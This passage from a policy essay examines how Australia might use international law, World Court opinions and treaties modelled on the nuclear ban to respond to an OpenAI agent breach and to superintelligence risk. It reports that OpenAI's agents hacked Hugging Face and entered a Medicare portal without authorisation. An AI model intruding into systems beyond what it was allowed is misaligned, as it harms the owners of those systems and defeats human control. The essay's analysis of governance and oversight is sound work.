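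A claim against the United States would be much harder because OpenAI is a private company, so Australia would have to show that the American government failed to supervise it properly. In June the government could say it had no reason to expect such a breach. OpenAI found the Australian incidents only when it reviewed its past training, after its agents had hacked the American technology firm Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). That defence would be much weaker if an agent did the same thing in 2027. By October 2026 OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, so no government hosting such a company can now call such incidents unforeseeable.

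The harm was also slight. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, called the intrusion's direct implications "minor", whereas the no-harm rule requires serious damage. Australia could instead argue, as it did about French fallout, that the intrusion violated its sovereignty whether or not it caused damage. But the French state carried out the nuclear tests itself, and governments disagree about whether entering a foreign computer without damaging it violates sovereignty. The right to life would not help either, since nobody's life was in danger.

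Australia's best complaint concerns the delay. In 2001 the law of the sea tribunal told Ireland and Britain that "prudence and caution" required them to exchange information about the risks of a British nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea. By analogy, a state that hosts AI companies should tell other countries about the dangers it knows of. In this case the company knew about the breach, but its government may not have. Australia would therefore have to argue that due diligence requires the United States to make developers report such breaches. An advisory opinion on the second draft question could establish that requirement.

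Australia has no court where it can bring the claim, because the United States would have to agree to be sued. An advisory opinion would not need US agreement, but it could not award Australia anything.

Albanese called the breach "unacceptable" and expressed "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Those words would carry little weight in a legal dispute with the United States, because he did not name a broken rule and was addressing a company. Australia could avoid the mistakes that weakened its case against France and the Marshall Islands' case against Britain by sending Washington a diplomatic note stating which duty the United States had failed to perform. The note would also strain relations with an ally that has already objected to Australia's technology laws.

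Australia has made more progress through its own legislation. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of the review and promised a safety regulator, independent checks of advanced models and compulsory reporting of breaches. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told parliament they would welcome a reporting law, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The laws are due before parliament in 2027. They would bind companies that want to do business in Australia, but a foreign laboratory with no interest in the Australian market could ignore them.

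### A treaty without the main developers

Other countries could adopt similar rules together, and a treaty could go further than reporting. Its members could forbid activities at home that the leading developers depend on:

| What members could forbid | Possible effect on the main developers | Closest rule in the nuclear ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Training very powerful models on their territory | Small at first, because most of this training happens elsewhere | No developing or possessing nuclear weapons |
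| Hosting data centres that train or run such models | Fewer sites with land and electricity | No stationing of nuclear weapons |
| Supplying advanced chips, chip-making machines or their parts | Potentially severe, because few countries make them | No assistance with prohibited activities |
| Investing in the companies | Less money for expansion | No explicit rule on financing |
| Buying systems from companies that refuse safety checks | Lost revenue | None |

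These measures could exert more pressure than the nuclear ban has. The nuclear-armed states make their own warheads and sell none to the public, so they lose no supplies or sales from a boycott by Austria or Kiribati. But AI companies need foreign suppliers and customers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips.

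Australia also has some leverage. TimesLIVE reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have partnerships with planned data centres that would be among the country's biggest, and that these were awaiting government clearance when the breach became public. The government has also refused to exempt the companies from copyright law, so they must negotiate with Australian rights holders before training models on their work. But a developer that cannot build near Sydney can look for a site in another country, so a refusal matters more if many possible hosts refuse together.

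Most of the leverage belongs to states that are unlikely to use it against Washington. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are important to the chip industry and rely on American nuclear protection. Taiwan depends on American support against China and is not a UN member. A treaty joined mainly by small island states would constrain AI companies no more than the nuclear ban constrains arsenals. A single important supplier could make the treaty much more effective if it joined.

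Members that kept out foreign AI products could face legal challenges under trade agreements. A weaker version of the precautionary principle might help them, because it permits caution without requiring it. In an asbestos dispute, the World Trade Organization's appeal judges said that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A member could therefore defend an import restriction without proving that most experts share its fears.

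Several groups have drafted treaties, though most depend on the main developers' governments. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide limit on the computing power used to train any model, borrowing principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* describes a conditional treaty, under which members would pause development if government safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. Governments might find this easier to accept because nobody has to stop in advance, but they would have to agree on whose judgment counts, and the pause might come too late.

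The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, published the most detailed draft agreement in November 2025. MIRI considers superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* was written for "major governments around the world". It describes its numerical limits as guesses that need further study and suggests leaving such details to later agreements, as the NPT did with inspections.

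Another draft addresses countries that refuse to join. Its first article, quoted in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), bars members from developing superintelligence or allowing anything that "materially advance[s]" towards it. Members must also assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to "dissuade and prevent" such development in non-member states. The nuclear ban treaty has no comparable provision.

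This clause would not bind states outside the treaty, and the legality of acting on it would depend on the measures used. A country can usually stop selling chips to another, subject to its trade agreements. If "prevent" meant bombing a data centre, the UN Charter would forbid it except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and a feared future system would hardly count as an armed attack. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* also notes that the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes a related case for banning superintelligence, argues much less fully that a treaty is the best remedy and that states need it now.

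Plans for coalitions of middle powers start with the countries that do not host the leading developers. These countries would agree on limits first, then use trade and supply restrictions to persuade the United States and China to join. Johanna Weaver, Australia's former chief cyber negotiator at the UN, thinks her country could lead a campaign for better safeguards because it has a record of regulating technology despite American opposition. The main difficulty is that the first members would give up investment before they could achieve much. A treaty could reduce this problem by delaying its strictest rules until enough chip suppliers and data-centre hosts had joined.

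### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Private ownership of AI developers makes it harder to hold a state responsible but easier to pressure the developer. The nuclear-armed states control their own arsenals, and most could ignore the Marshall Islands' lawsuits. A company that wants customers and building permits has reason to answer a foreign legislature even when its government does not. OpenAI, for example, sent an executive across the Pacific to apologise to a parliamentary committee, although Altman declined to go.

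AI also benefits far more people directly. Deterrence may protect Kiribati, but nobody can identify a particular islander it has saved, whereas an islander might use AI to translate a medical leaflet. UNESCO's recommendation encourages states to use AI to protect the right to life, for example by controlling outbreaks of disease. A general ban on AI would therefore have much less support than a ban on nuclear weapons, and objectors have to specify which systems or methods they oppose. Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, said that AI "is not a technology that we can run away from" (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026).

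The dispute about risk is also deeper for AI, because experts disagree about whether the worst outcome is possible at all, while the argument about nuclear war is mainly about its probability. In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language, more than a third agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. A court could hardly settle that dispute, but it could use incidents like the Medicare breach as evidence that developers sometimes fail to control systems they already have.

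Nuclear law can distinguish possessing a weapon from firing it, but AI has no moment equivalent to firing. A company trains a system, tests it, releases it and updates it, and harm can occur at any stage. The agent that entered the Medicare portal came from a model OpenAI had not released, so a ban on dangerous products would not have covered it. Rules for AI have to apply during development, when outsiders know least about what is happening.

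No treaty contains an AI equivalent of Article VI, so the governments of the main developers have made no promise that others could accuse them of breaking. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, comes closest. It requires each party to assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or ban, but it does not require any party to adopt one, and it does not specifically address the risk of extinction.

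This gap also helps objectors. No treaty recognises certain countries as lawful developers of superintelligence, as the NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states. A judge would not have decades of settled practice to weigh, as Schwebel did with deterrence, and other governments have not had decades to adjust to such a practice. A state that protests now in clear legal terms does so while any customary rule is still at an early stage.

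The pace of AI development may be the most serious difference for both routes. The Court took 19 months to answer the General Assembly's question about nuclear weapons and more than two years to answer the one about climate change. The ban treaty entered into force more than ten years after the 2010 NPT conference. Nuclear arsenals changed slowly enough for the opinion and the treaty to remain relevant. An opinion on AI requested in 2027 might arrive in 2029, after developers had replaced today's systems several times. The question should therefore be about duties that apply to any dangerous system, rather than technical thresholds.

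Speed also affects the treaty's leverage. Druzin and colleagues warn that AI is code and that the barriers to building it are falling, whereas nuclear weapons need materials that inspectors can monitor. Limits on chips and data centres work only while dangerous systems require large numbers of chips. If developers learn to build such systems with far fewer chips, the countries that supply the chips or host the data centres will lose most of their influence.

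### Objections so far

The nearest equivalents to the campaign for the nuclear ban have come from experts and citizens. Just Security reports that in September 2025 more than 300 experts and 90 organisations called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. They were particularly worried about agents that act with little supervision. With less than a month left, governments had not reached an agreement.

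A month later the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories want a prohibition on superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Requiring public buy-in makes this partly an objection about consent, since even a safe system would not meet that condition if the public did not want one. But the statement does not specify which countries' publics must agree. If American support were enough, people in Kiribati would again be living with a risk that others had accepted for them.

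Surveys show considerable unease about AI. In August 2026, before the Medicare breach became public, JWS Research found that 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk, 17 per cent saw it as an opportunity and 28 per cent were conflicted. In a poll of American adults published by the Future of Life Institute in 2025, 64 per cent opposed developing superhuman AI, either until it is proven safe or permanently. Neither result shows how much risk people would accept in return for better medicine or higher incomes. The American figure suggests that many people in the main developers' country share the objection, so the dispute is not simply between host states and the rest.

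Governments have mostly asked for safer development. Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, told the General Assembly in September 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The UN has since created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue on AI governance, but neither can forbid anything. In September 2026 Albanese called for greater controls on AI during a visit to the UN, citing the hacking of a government website, Bloomberg reported. His government still wants data centres and investment, and in November he said, "You can't turn it off and pretend it isn't happening."

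Australia has objected to how companies develop AI, but not to the risk itself. In a fuller objection, Australia would tell the states that host the main developers that it does not consent to that risk.

No public record shows that any government had proposed asking the World Court about AI by early December 2026. The request for an opinion on climate change began with students who lobbied their own governments, and a coalition of island states led by Vanuatu then took the idea to the General Assembly, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026). Campaigners for an opinion on AI would also need a government willing to take their idea to the General Assembly.
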